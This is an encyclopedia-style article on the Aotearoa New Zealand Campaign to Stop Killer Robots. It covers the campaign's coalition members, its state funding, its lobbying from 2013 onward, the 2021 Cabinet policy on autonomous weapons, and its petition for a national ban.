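# The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

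## Who the campaign is and what it asks for

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of New Zealand non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that opposes weapons able to choose and attack targets on their own. Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country. The campaign started in April 2013 as the local arm of a global coalition, Stop Killer Robots. Peace Movement Aotearoa, New Zealand's national peace network, has coordinated it since then. The campaign asks the New Zealand government to pass a domestic law against such weapons and to support an international treaty to prohibit and regulate them. Its recent documents use the name Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand, and since 2023 it has also addressed other military uses of AI.

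### The weapons, and where states discuss them

"Killer robot" is the campaigners' name for an autonomous weapon system. States have no agreed definition, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of the views governments sent him. New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives a common working definition: weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". A person still switches the weapon on, but what it then hits, and when, depends on sensors and software.

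Loitering munitions come close to this. Ingvild Bode, who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, describes them in NZCity's *From landmines to killer robots* (2024) as small drones that circle over an area, look for pre-programmed types of target and destroy themselves in the attack. Early models attacked radar installations. More recent ones, Bode says, have attacked vehicles and people in Ukraine, Syria and Libya, though outsiders can rarely tell whether a human approved a given strike. In the same article, Kobi Leins, who writes on war technology and international law, objects to the name "killer robots" because it makes people think of sentient machines and distracts from how the technology works. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had tried to prevent that confusion at the global launch in 2013 by saying that these were computer-directed weapons and nothing like the Terminator.

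Campaigners want to preserve what they call meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, judge and decide each use of force well enough to answer for it. An officer who approves whatever the screen recommends would not meet this requirement. In their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025), Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand say that operators must understand the system's capabilities and limits, evaluate the context fully, and make "mindful firing decisions" without assuming that the technology is accurate. Governments have suggested more mechanical tests, such as whether people can restrict a weapon's targets, area and running time, or shut it down. Some reject the concept, and the United Nations report records the view that focusing on it is not useful and that no single standard would suit every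 weapon.

Most of this argument has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any one state can stop an agreement. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in August 2020 that a few military powers, "most notably Russia and the United States", had blocked progress in this way.

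### Founding and membership

Seven NGOs set up the global coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 with 22 organisations in 10 countries. Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) reported the New Zealand campaign the next day. The campaign had five supporting groups: the Human Rights Foundation, Pax Christi, The Peace Place, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and Peace Movement Aotearoa. A month later, Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013) named a sixth, Quaker Peace and Service.

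The campaign grew slowly after that. By August 2020 it listed ten supporters, after adding the Anglican Pacifist Fellowship, Christian World Service (CWS), the Human Rights Lawyers Association and the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand. The forum, a technology-sector association, stands out in a list of churches, pacifists and human rights groups. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 11 organisations in November 2021. CWS, for example, uses its *Stop Killer Robots* page to tell readers to speak to their member of Parliament, share a campaign guide for churches, and mention its own submission supporting the campaign's petition for a national ban.

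The global coalition grew much faster. Stop Killer Robots has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to its *About Us* page. The campaign is the only New Zealand entry on the coalition's membership list, so the local groups count as one member.

Peace Movement Aotearoa describes itself as a founding member of the global coalition. It joined at the start and ran the coalition's work in New Zealand, but it was not one of the seven NGOs that met in New York or one of the nine on the first steering committee, which took the coalition's main decisions. No New Zealand organisation sits on the current twelve-member committee.

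New Zealand's closer tie to the leadership was Mary Wareham, of the arms division of Human Rights Watch, who was the coalition's first global coordinator from 2012 until March 2021. She had written a master's thesis at a New Zealand university on the implications of banning landmines, and in 1996 she went to work for the international campaign for a ban. From 2007 to 2012 she was back in Wellington, where, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand Sits Out Killer Robots Debate* (2015), she coordinated the national campaigns on landmines and cluster munitions. She therefore knew the ministries and the local peace groups before the killer robots campaign existed. Human Rights Watch is one of the coalition's founders, so when it writes about the New Zealand campaign, as it often does, it is describing an ally.

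### Peace Movement Aotearoa, its people and its money

Local and national peace groups established Peace Movement Aotearoa in 1981, and it became an incorporated society the following year. It is more a network than a mass organisation, and its mailing lists include more than 150 contacts in peace, church, human rights and social justice groups, according to its *NGO information for the biennial report of the UN Secretary-General* (2022). Killer robots are one of many issues it works on. It also coordinates New Zealand's campaigns on nuclear weapons, military spending, landmines and cluster munitions, and is the national contact for the networks on explosive weapons and child soldiers. It runs an annual white poppy appeal that pays for research scholarships, and keeps a public archive of New Zealand's disarmament statements, which it describes as the only place online where they are all available.

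Its youth project, yDISARM, has worked mainly on autonomous and nuclear weapons. The young members issued a Youth Call for Action on Autonomous Weapons in support of the petition, and spoke at its online handover in September 2021 and at a joint forum with Australians that December.

The 2022 report names only one officer, Edwina Hughes, who coordinates Peace Movement Aotearoa and the killer robots campaign. Since 2019 she has also sat on the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, which advises the government and recommends grants for public education on disarmament. An official list of members for 2022 to 2025, obtained under the Official Information Act and published online as FYI's *Annex*, includes Hughes, as well as Wareham as deputy chair. The campaign's leaders therefore criticise government policy while also advising the government through the committee.

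The government also pays for part of the work. Since 2011 Peace Movement Aotearoa has received grants from the Disarmament Education UN Implementation Fund, a small state fund for educating the public about disarmament. Community Matters' *Disarmament Education UN Implementation Fund Previous Grants*, a page on the government's community funding site, lists $30,000 in about 2016–17 for purposes that included "campaign coordination". In 2018 Fletcher Tabuteau, then parliamentary under-secretary for foreign affairs, announced that the whole fund would rise from $150,000 to $200,000 a year, Scoop reported, and the organisation's grant rose too. Community Matters' records show that it received $60,000 in 2019/20, a peak of $68,040 in 2020/21, and $65,000 in 2024/25. Its grants over those six years totalled $394,560, close to a third of everything the fund gave out. A separate trust gave it another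 $21,492, according to Community Matters' *Peace and Disarmament Education Trust 2025/26 round two record of grants*.

None of these records splits the money by campaign, so the share that goes to killer robots is unknown. It cannot be large, because the whole grant would cover roughly one modest salary and also has to support work on nuclear disarmament, landmines and other causes. The campaign has published correspondingly little under its own name. Scoop's *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* page lists seven press releases between August 2018 and February 2023.

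There is little sign that state funding has made the campaign cautious, even though applicants must show how their plans would advance New Zealand's disarmament "interests and profile", according to Community Matters' *What aims should we align our Disarmament Education UN Implementation Fund request*. In August 2020, while receiving government grants, the campaign called New Zealand's stance on killer robots "disappointingly weak".

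### Two demands and three rules

The global coalition's launch statement called for a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons through an international treaty, "as well as through national laws and other measures". By August 2018 the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was asking its own government for both, and it has continued to do so. It wants legislation to prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons in New Zealand, and New Zealand's full support for starting treaty negotiations.

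The proposed content of the treaty has changed more. In 2020 the campaign defined a killer robot as a weapon that selects and attacks targets "without any meaningful human control". Such a weapon is objectionable by definition, and the obvious remedy is to ban them all. Cabinet and the Red Cross use a broader definition, which requires only that no one intervenes after activation. Some autonomous weapons that meet this definition might remain under adequate control, the usual example being a ship's anti-missile system. Several governments told the United Nations that defences of this sort have been in service for decades without legal controversy. A treaty built on the broader definition therefore has to forbid some weapons and regulate others.

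By November 2021 the campaign was asking for exactly that. Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* lists three rules, which it attributes to the global coalition, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others:

- a general duty on states to keep any use of force under meaningful human control;
- bans on autonomous weapons that people cannot control in this way, and on those that would target human beings;
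- positive obligations to make sure that people keep control over every system the treaty still allows.

The ban on targeting people covers some weapons that the general duty of control alone would not. For example, a loitering munition that recognises human figures might pass a test of human control if an attentive, well-trained operator watched a small area for ten minutes. The campaign would still forbid it, because the machine would be picking out people by sensor data and code. In its submission, reprinted in the United Nations report of 2024, the campaign calls preventing this the "key underlying ethical imperative" and says that a prohibition must be the starting point. It treats control as partly an ethical matter too, but also as a practical way to keep someone accountable for breaches of humanitarian law.

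Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that machines could be more precise than soldiers and make fewer mistakes. In the NZCity profile, Wareham replies that governments once justified anti-personnel mines in the same terms. That may be fair as history, but it does not settle whether a particular machine would kill fewer civilians. The argument from dignity does not depend on the answer, because its objection is to software selecting people for death, however accurate the software becomes. It will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of casualties.

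In its submission, the campaign also favours general rules over a list of banned models, arguing that a list would soon be out of date. It wants the rules to cover police forces, border agencies and prisons as well as armies.

### The argument from New Zealand's disarmament record

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a national law against such weapons, although New Zealand is a small country with no known programme to build them. It argues mainly that a treaty will take years even after negotiations open, and that national legislation "does not need to wait for international action". In December 2022 it added that a law would keep New Zealand and New Zealanders from becoming involved in developing or deploying the weapons in the meantime. Both points would hold even if other countries ignored the law. Human Rights Watch makes a more ambitious argument that depends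 on other governments following. It says strong legislation in New Zealand would reinforce an emerging norm and "provide momentum to international efforts".

The campaign draws on a national story in which New Zealand banned nuclear weapons when larger countries would not, and the rest of the world later came to agree. Three statutes are relevant to this story, and they differ from one another more than it suggests.

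The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act of 1987 keeps nuclear weapons out of the country and nuclear-powered ships out of its internal waters. It implements several agreements, including the 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. That treaty left each member free to admit foreign ships carrying nuclear weapons, so New Zealand legislated ahead of international law when it refused them by statute. The United States had already suspended its security obligations to New Zealand over the same policy in 1986. A worldwide treaty against nuclear weapons followed only in 2017, and the nuclear powers have not joined it.

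For landmines and cluster munitions, the treaties came first, and New Zealand then wrote them into domestic law. States concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and New Zealand passed its Anti-Personnel Mines Prohibition Act in 1998. The Convention on Cluster Munitions dates from 2008 and the Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act from 2009. New Zealand showed leadership in the earlier diplomacy, as a member of the core groups of states that, according to Wareham's account for Human Rights Watch, led both treaty processes.

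The precedents support different demands. The landmine and cluster munition bans are good evidence for a treaty, especially one negotiated outside the CCW, where no single state can veto it. They don't support the claim that a national law should come first. The campaign's only precedent for that claim is the part of the nuclear-free Act that went beyond the Treaty of Rarotonga, and the Act is much better evidence that a small state can bind itself against an ally's wishes than that other states will then do the same.

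The campaign seems to know this, or is at least careful. When it criticised the government in August 2020 for staying on the sidelines, it cited New Zealand's role in negotiating the 2008 and 2017 treaties but did not mention the 1987 Act. It uses the record mainly as a standard to hold ministers to. In 2022 it wrote that if New Zealand really has a principled position on disarmament, "as it so often states", it should act on it. The campaign's allies are more flattering. Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand to push for new international law* praises a "proud history of leading international disarmament efforts".

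Ministers cite the same history as a diplomatic credential. Tabuteau also used the words "proud history", about nuclear disarmament, when he announced the larger education fund in 2018. Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister who brought in the 2021 policy of seeking international limits on autonomous weapons, considered the country "strongly placed" to work with other nations, according to Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021). In a statement in Inside Government, he also promised that New Zealand could address the risks while "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners". This meant that its forces could still operate alongside those of its allies, which the nuclear-free policy had conspicuously failed to ensure.

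An academic analysis in The Conversation in August 2021 called the hope of another "anti-nuclear moment" premature. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in military autonomy, and if New Zealand led a movement against it, its forces might be shut out of joint exercises. New Zealand companies and researchers might also develop technologies, such as robotics or computer vision, that weapons programmes elsewhere could use, and the possible rewards of military-related projects attracted some engineers. The article expected public opinion to have little effect on the government's watchful position. It was too pessimistic about the treaty, since Cabinet came out for new international law within three months. Its warning about a domestic law is harder to dismiss, because a ban on development and production could also inhibit profitable civilian research in AI and robotics. Parliament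 would also have to decide for itself which systems counted as autonomous weapons, whereas in 1998 and 2009 it could take its definitions from a finished treaty.

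## Lobbying for a government position, 2013 to 2021

The campaign first approached the government on 23 May 2013, a month after its launch, when it wrote to Murray McCully, the Minister of Foreign Affairs, about a report due before the UN Human Rights Council the following week. In it, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged states to halt work on lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on rules for them. According to Peace Movement Aotearoa, the campaign asked the government to endorse Heyns's four recommendations and explain its policy publicly.

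McCully replied on 12 July that the government had no firm policy yet but the matter deserved further thought. He wrote that New Zealand would keep attending the international discussions and would "develop national policy in this area". Campaigners reminded the government of that promise over the next seven years.

### "Listening mode"

New Zealand spoke at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. According to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in*, its brief statement identified human control as a key subject for further legal and ethical work. At the second meeting, in April 2015, its officials said they were in "listening mode". Mary Wareham, then the global coalition's coordinator, complained to RNZ (2015) that a country with a seat on the UN Security Council had said nothing. Human Rights Watch contrasted this with the active part taken by the United States,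 China, Israel and Russia. That comparison is a little unfair, since those states had weapons programmes to defend and New Zealand had none, but silence seemed unlikely to produce the promised policy.

In August 2015 Peace Movement Aotearoa held a forum in Wellington to call for a pre-emptive ban. The speakers included Marnie Lloydd of the New Zealand Red Cross and Thomas Nash of Article 36, a British group that had helped found the global coalition. The subject was in the news because of an open letter calling for a ban. About two weeks after the letter appeared, the *Otago Daily Times* ran Munro's long feature *Machine Gunners*, in which all six New Zealand-based experts supported a ban. They included a philosopher, a lawyer and the head of an Auckland laboratory that animates lifelike faces.

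McCully gave the newspaper a less forthcoming answer than the one he had given the campaign in 2013. He said the technology did not yet exist and New Zealand would form its position "in concert with other governments" once they better understood its effects and where to draw the line between automated and autonomous weapons. National policy would now follow international agreement instead of contributing to it. That line is hard to draw, and states still dispute it, but no government will clarify its position if each waits for the others to do so first. Robert Patman, a politics professor at the University of Otago, made much the same point in the feature and predicted that "people power" would eventually force countries to adopt a united approach.

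The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tried again after a Labour-led government took office in 2017. On 27 August 2018, as more than 70 states gathered in Geneva, the campaign said that New Zealand's position "remains unclear", while Austria and others were proposing to open treaty negotiations in 2019. Less than three weeks later, the European Parliament voted overwhelmingly for a ban, and the campaign issued a release telling New Zealand to do the same, according to Scoop's archive.

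By 2019 the pressure was coming from AI researchers as well as peace groups. In March a letter circulated among AI researchers, addressed to Winston Peters, the minister for disarmament and arms control, and copied to the prime minister's chief science adviser. The text, which one signatory posted on a blog as *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), called on the government to "take a clear stand against weaponizing AI". In April the campaign organised a speaking tour for Wareham. The AI Forum, a campaign supporter, advertised the events on its website, including a lunchtime briefing on 16 April at the Christchurch office of Christian World Service on why New Zealand needed a coherent policy for its disarmament diplomacy.

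Peters's reply to the campaign is dated the same day. He wrote, "Our view is that international law already sets limits" on such weapons, and said New Zealand would use existing law to ensure that people always kept meaningful control. After almost six years, the campaign had a government position of sorts. Peters accepted the principle of human control but rejected the new treaty that campaigners thought necessary to secure it.

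On 2 May 2019 Parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee heard a briefing on killer robots. Wareham told its members that using AI as a tool for killing crossed a dangerous line, according to RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019). The campaign later wrote that committee members had "repeatedly urged" New Zealand to take a principled position, but the government did not change its stance.

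In August 2020 Human Rights Watch published a review of 97 countries' policies and counted 30 that wanted a ban. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that New Zealand was not one of them. It also complained that New Zealand diplomats had spoken abroad of governments working with civil society on the problem, but that the government had not done so "to any discernible degree" at home. With an election coming, it suggested that voters ask the parties about a national law and a treaty.

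The list of 30 countries helps to explain the government's caution. It included Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and China, though China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. It did not include Australia, Britain, Canada or the United States, so by joining, New Zealand would have taken a different position from the countries its forces train and fight beside.

### A new minister and a faster process

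Phil Twyford became minister for disarmament and arms control after the October 2020 election. He had been the founding director of Oxfam New Zealand, had later run Oxfam's global advocacy from Washington, and had held the disarmament portfolio for Labour in opposition. *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems*, NZTech's invitation to a consultation in June 2021, credited him with having "accelerated the pace of policy development".

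He did much of this in public. In 2021 he spoke to New Zealand's main multilateral allies, lectured at universities, addressed a symposium of experts in April and hosted a dialogue at parliament in August. The dialogue's speakers came from the New Zealand Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental groups, so the August 2020 complaint about civil society no longer applied.

Twyford did not promise campaigners everything they wanted. At a lecture at the University of Otago in May, he said that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in practice, although there was a line it should not cross. *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS* (Currie, 2021), an irreverent report for the student magazine *Critic*, quotes his reply to a question about disarmament within New Zealand. "My role is purely international",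 he answered, adding that nobody in government was rethinking the country's military fundamentals. The Conversation's *New Zealand could take a global lead in controlling the development of 'killer robots'*, published after the August dialogue, said that his statements "tended to waver between bullish and reserved".

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) commissioned a public survey in 2021 to inform the policy, according to MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The polling company Colmar Brunton asked 2,000 people about the use of autonomous weapons and what the government should do. Human Rights Watch reported that 72 percent opposed the use of such weapons. Opposition was 81 percent among women and 62 percent among men, and opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group. The Conversation reported that respondents strongly supported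 government action to ban or limit the weapons. These results made it politically easier for Twyford to support restrictions, but they could not settle his disagreements with the campaign over details, such as whether a treaty should forbid every system that targets people.

The June consultation in Auckland was for technology companies, and AI Forum members could attend free. Twyford and Katy Donnelly, who led the ministry's work on autonomous weapons, invited the industry's views. The organisers asked whether regulation could affect products that companies were developing, how much human control was ethically acceptable, and how New Zealand could stop others from using its technology for harm. They also asked how to "protect innovation in policy development" and warned that rules might unintentionally harm the industry. The AI Forum supported the campaign and also gave businesses a way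 to argue for narrower rules.

In September Twyford told an online conference held by the Austrian government that New Zealand was working on an "all of government" policy with its military and technology sectors, taking economic development into account. The policy would be a platform for pushing for new binding rules, according to Acheson and Pytlak (2021) in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*. Twyford announced this direction two months before Cabinet ministers made their decision.

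### What ministers agreed in November 2021

Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee, with the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, in the chair, approved the policy on 16 November 2021, and Twyford announced it on 30 November. According to the minute released by Cabinet, ministers noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them, but also that unregulated future systems would pose serious legal, ethical and security risks. They placed the weapons on a spectrum, from existing systems they called acceptable to future ones that would operate wholly outside human control, with the danger generally increasing towards the latter. New Zealand therefore no longer had to find a single line between automated and autonomous weapons before it could have a policy, which was the problem McCully had raised in 2015.

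The committee agreed that there was "an urgent need to agree new and adequate rules", reversing Peters's 2019 position. New Zealand would argue for a legally binding instrument with two parts. One would expressly prohibit systems that are not "sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". The other would place controls on all other autonomous weapons so that people exercised sufficient control or oversight from design to use. A drone whose software kept changing its criteria for a target after launch, so that no commander could foresee what it would hit, would fall under the ban. A drone with thoroughly tested software and tight limits on where and how long it could search would probably be legal but regulated.

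The minute's wording is looser than the campaign's. Ministers settled for "sufficient human control or oversight" and did not use "meaningful human control", the phrase Peters himself had used in 2019. Oversight can mean less than control, since a supervisor who watches a dozen drones and can call them off oversees each attack without deciding on any of them.

Ministers also agreed to support interim measures, such as non-binding guidelines, declarations and norms, as long as these did not undermine binding law later. They backed efforts to strengthen weapons reviews, the legal checks that states make before adopting a new weapon. In Geneva, New Zealand would seek a more ambitious mandate for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts at the treaty's review conference that December. It would stay open to other forums and try to lead a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups.

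Twyford's announcement, as Inside Government published it, promised interoperability with defence partners and assured the technology sector that it could still pursue "the opportunities the peaceful development of AI presents". The minute states neither assurance explicitly. The policy protects these interests mainly by not restricting them. An ally's autonomous weapon is a problem only if it is too unpredictable or uncontrollable to pass the test, and nothing in the minute restricts what a New Zealand company may build. The minute does not address the friction that a treaty with real prohibitions could still cause if New Zealand joined and its partners did not.

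### The campaign's three objections

The campaign welcomed the policy on the day it was announced. Its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, said the campaign was impressed by the effort to win agreement across government and the technology industry, and called the result "a good basis to move forward". In the same statement, the campaign named three faults in the policy.

It objected first that the policy did not prohibit weapons that target people. Ministers had chosen predictability and control as their tests, which suited their stated aim of "appropriately nuanced" rules that left room for military benefits. The minute contains no explicit reason for omitting such a ban, which the International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended in May 2021. The prohibition mentions "ethical requirements" but covers only weapons that fail them because they are unpredictable or uncontrollable. It would not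 cover a machine that reliably killed the intended category of person.

The second fault was the lack of a national law, which the campaign had requested in the petition it handed over in September. The government had framed its policy as an approach to international engagement, and Twyford had already described his role in those terms. The government later explained its position in MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the UN Secretary General on autonomous weapon systems*, which calls multilaterally agreed rules "the most robust way" to address the concerns. That is a sound reason to prefer a treaty but a weak argument against also having a national law, because a country can have both, as New Zealand does for landmines. The worry about civilian research in AI and robotics is a stronger objection, and the organisers had asked companies about it at the Auckland consultation.

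The campaign's third objection was to non-binding measures, which it feared "aggressive states" would encourage in order to delay anything stronger. The government's answer was the proviso that interim steps must not prejudice binding law, and MFAT still describes voluntary initiatives as useful for sharing good practice and building norms on the way to a treaty. A declaration can get states used to a rule before they are willing to sign a binding one, but it can also give a reluctant state something harmless to sign instead. New Zealand's proviso covers only its own intentions and does not bind other states.

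### Whose policy was it?

Wareham, an ally of the New Zealand campaign, wrote in a Human Rights Watch article that the decision "comes after eight years of pressure" from the campaign. Wareham stopped short of saying that the pressure caused the decision, and also credited Twyford with driving the process forward. Stop Killer Robots congratulated New Zealand campaigners on reaching a milestone. Twyford thanked the international campaign for its "tireless work" in making the case for action, along with everyone who had taken part in the process, but did not name the New Zealand campaign.

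The Cabinet minute does not mention the campaign, the petition or the survey, and it refers to civil society only as part of the coalition that New Zealand hoped to build. The only outside influence visible in it is military, in the remark that close partners were pursuing these weapons. This does not show who persuaded whom, and too much should not be read into it, because minutes record decisions and seldom record who lobbied for them.

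The order of events is better evidence, and the change of minister explains the timing of the policy far better than the campaign's pressure does. From 2013 to 2020 the campaign pressed governments led by both main parties and got one unkept promise and one refusal. The government then adopted a policy within about a year of Twyford's appointment, though the campaign had not suddenly become much stronger. The handover of the petition cannot have set the policy's direction either, because the government's disarmament strategy had signalled support for binding rules earlier in 2021, and Twyford had told the Austrian conference about his plans two weeks before he received the petition.

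The policy's structure also has a source outside New Zealand. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Richard Moyes (2021) judged that the talks in Geneva had by then settled on a combination of prohibitions and regulations for a broad class of autonomous weapons. Moyes works for Article 36 and had reason to be pleased, but Belgium, which was chairing the talks, also told the Austrian conference that it saw states converging on a two-part approach. Cabinet adopted that structure three months later. McCully had said in 2015 that New Zealand would take a position once the international community was clearer, and on this point that is roughly what happened.

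The campaign still played a part. The global coalition it belonged to had spent years arguing for new law in Geneva and was partly responsible for the international shift. In New Zealand, the campaign had obtained the 2013 promise and kept it from being forgotten through two changes of prime minister, and its arguments had reached a parliamentary committee. When Twyford, a sympathetic minister, arrived, the issue already had a record, a set of demands and people ready to speak at his events. Given his background, he might well have taken up autonomous weapons anyway, but he would probably have moved more slowly if nobody in New Zealand had been asking for a policy.

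The campaign had the least influence on the details. Ministers accepted its call for a treaty, which by then had wide international support and threatened no one in New Zealand. They did not adopt its proposals for a national law and a ban on targeting people, either of which might have limited what New Zealand's companies could develop or what its military partners could use.

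## The petition for a national ban and what followed in New Zealand

Parliament already had a request for a national law when ministers left one out of the 2021 policy. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had launched its "Act Now on Killer Robots" petition on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day, less than two months after the election that led to Phil Twyford becoming disarmament minister. The campaign asked the House of Representatives to pass a law against "the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems in New Zealand" and to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit such weapons and so keep the use of force under meaningful human control.

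Twyford received the petition on 29 September 2021. The campaign held the handover online because of lockdown restrictions, according to Scoop. Murray Overton, the national director of Christian World Service (CWS), told him over Zoom that there were "already too many ways to kill and maim people". In the speech, which CWS (2021) published, Overton added that the world had spent nearly US$2 trillion on its militaries the year before. CWS did not give the number of signatures, and neither did the campaign in its long account of the petition, issued in December 2022. The number was probably modest, since petitioners usually publicise a large one.

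### The submissions and the committees

The standing of the campaign's supporters was more impressive. Submissions came from the appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, from AI researchers in an open letter, from the young people behind the Youth Call for Action, and from eight non-governmental organisations and individuals. According to the campaign, all stressed the urgent need for action in New Zealand.

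Not all the submissions were independent of the campaign. The campaign filed the petition in the name of Edwina Hughes, who sat on the advisory committee, and Peace Movement Aotearoa's own youth project had produced the Youth Call. CWS, which also made a submission, is a campaign member. The researchers' letter probably counted for more, because its signatories understood the technology and the law would apply to their own field. Despite the overlap, the advisory committee's view also mattered, because the committee advised the government on disarmament and was asking Parliament for a law that government policy did not include.

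A select committee that did not usually deal with disarmament considered the petition first and heard the campaign on 7 April 2022. By then Cabinet had agreed to argue for a treaty, so the national law was the main request left to decide. In June the petition went to the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee, where killer robots had been on the agenda since 2013. The campaign complained that this committee chose not to hear from campaigners about recent developments before reporting.

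*Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade*, an unofficial index on charitydata.co.nz, dates the committee's report to 31 October 2022, while the campaign says it was released in November. The committee was working through a backlog of petitions and reported on seven between 20 October and 9 December, including ones about the government of Myanmar and a proposed embassy in Israel.

According to the campaign, the committee wrote that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work, but did not fully support the request for domestic action. This went further than the government's policy, which mentions no domestic law. "Accompany" could mean that Parliament should legislate while the talks continued, or that it should wait and write a finished treaty into law, as it did for landmines. The campaign evidently took the committee to mean something closer to waiting.

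This account comes from a disappointed petitioner and gives the committee's conclusion without the reasons. The campaign complained that the committee had apparently confused autonomous search and rescue systems with autonomous weapons, and this complaint may hint at those reasons. The members may have been confused, or they may have worried, reasonably, that a law against the weapons would also cover useful civilian machines.

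A select committee cannot make a government introduce a law that the committee recommends. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that the proposal deserved cross-party support, but there is little sign that it got any. According to an index on charitydata.co.nz, none of the bills the foreign affairs committee had reported on by May 2026 concerned autonomous weapons. They dealt with matters such as free trade agreements, the defence workforce and Anzac Day. The index would not include a bill that went to another committee or a member's bill still waiting in the ballot.

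### What a national law would change

The campaign argued for legislating first because it expected a treaty to take years, and that forecast has held up well. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using a draft set of elements from the Geneva talks as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the global coalition's research arm. Negotiations on a binding treaty had still not opened, so waiting for one from 2022 would have meant a delay of at least four years. In November, the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting legally binding controls, Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

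That shows a law need not wait, but whether it is worth passing depends on what it would change in a country with small armed forces and few arms makers. In reply to an official information request, the New Zealand Defence Force named only one autonomous weapon that it currently uses, the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (NZDF, 2025). Some navy ships have carried this radar-guided gun for decades. It can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself because they arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at each one.

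Whether a law would ban the Phalanx depends on how much it forbids. The gun counts as an autonomous weapon for both Cabinet and the campaign, which in December 2022 described such weapons as attacking without human intervention "beyond the initial activation". Banning everything that fits this description would remove those ships' last defence against a missile. The campaign's three rules for a treaty are narrower, and a law based on them would probably regulate the gun without banning it, because the crew decides when to switch it on and it fires only at what approaches the ship. This is slightly less certain because the campaign's rules forbid targeting people, and the gun can also fire at aircraft, which may have crews. But a carefully drafted law would exempt or regulate the Phalanx, and the Defence Force would then not have to give up any weapon it says it has.

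The law would matter more for what the Defence Force buys next. At present, a legal review of each new weapon is supposed to prevent unlawful purchases. MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) calls such reviews necessary but insufficient for autonomous weapons. It notes that states share no common standard for reviews and need not disclose the results, and it questions how reliably a review could assess what an autonomous weapon would do on a given occasion. The ministry was arguing for international rules, but the same weaknesses apply to New Zealand's own reviews. A statute would set a public limit that officials could not reinterpret in private. It would also bind later governments until Parliament changed it, whereas ministers can drop a Cabinet policy at any meeting.

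The ban on development would affect companies and researchers. Software that helps a rescue drone recognise a lost tramper could also help an armed drone recognise a soldier. If the law covered only complete weapons, a New Zealand firm could still sell that software to a foreign weapons maker, but extending the law to components could stop the rescue drone. Parliament could make intended use the test, but it is hard to prove what a developer intended. This is the strongest objection to the petition's first request, and the campaign barely addresses it in its reply to the committee. The ministry wrote in its submission that uncontrolled weapons with devastating effects could do "irreparable damage to the social licence" for AI generally. This partly answers the objection, because it means the technology sector could also lose from an absence of rules.

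How much a ban would hinder work with allies depends heavily on its wording. The petition asked for a ban on development, production and use "in New Zealand", and did not mention possession or visits by foreign forces. Under such a law, an American destroyer carrying banned weapons could dock in Auckland if it did not use them there, so the law need not cause another dispute like the one over nuclear ships. Allied units could not fire banned weapons on New Zealand training ranges, which would be inconvenient but would hardly cause a rift.

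By December 2022, the campaign seemed to want a law that also applied to New Zealanders abroad, when it spoke of keeping "New Zealand and New Zealanders" out of the development or deployment of these weapons. Such a law would have greater drawbacks than one that applied only within New Zealand. For example, if a New Zealand sailor passed a radar track to an American network and an American autonomous weapon used it to find its target, a court might have to decide whether the sailor had helped to use a banned weapon.

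The situation is realistic. In a reply about the US military's command network, NZDF (2025) explained that its personnel communicate through American networks when they operate alongside American forces, and that the United States controls partners' access. It added that "national policy caveats" help guide New Zealand personnel on multinational missions. New Zealand can therefore already limit what its personnel do in a coalition without leaving it. A statute would make those limits harder to waive and could expose individuals to prosecution, so it would need a clause on joint operations. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has such a clause, which allows its members to join operations with states outside the treaty.

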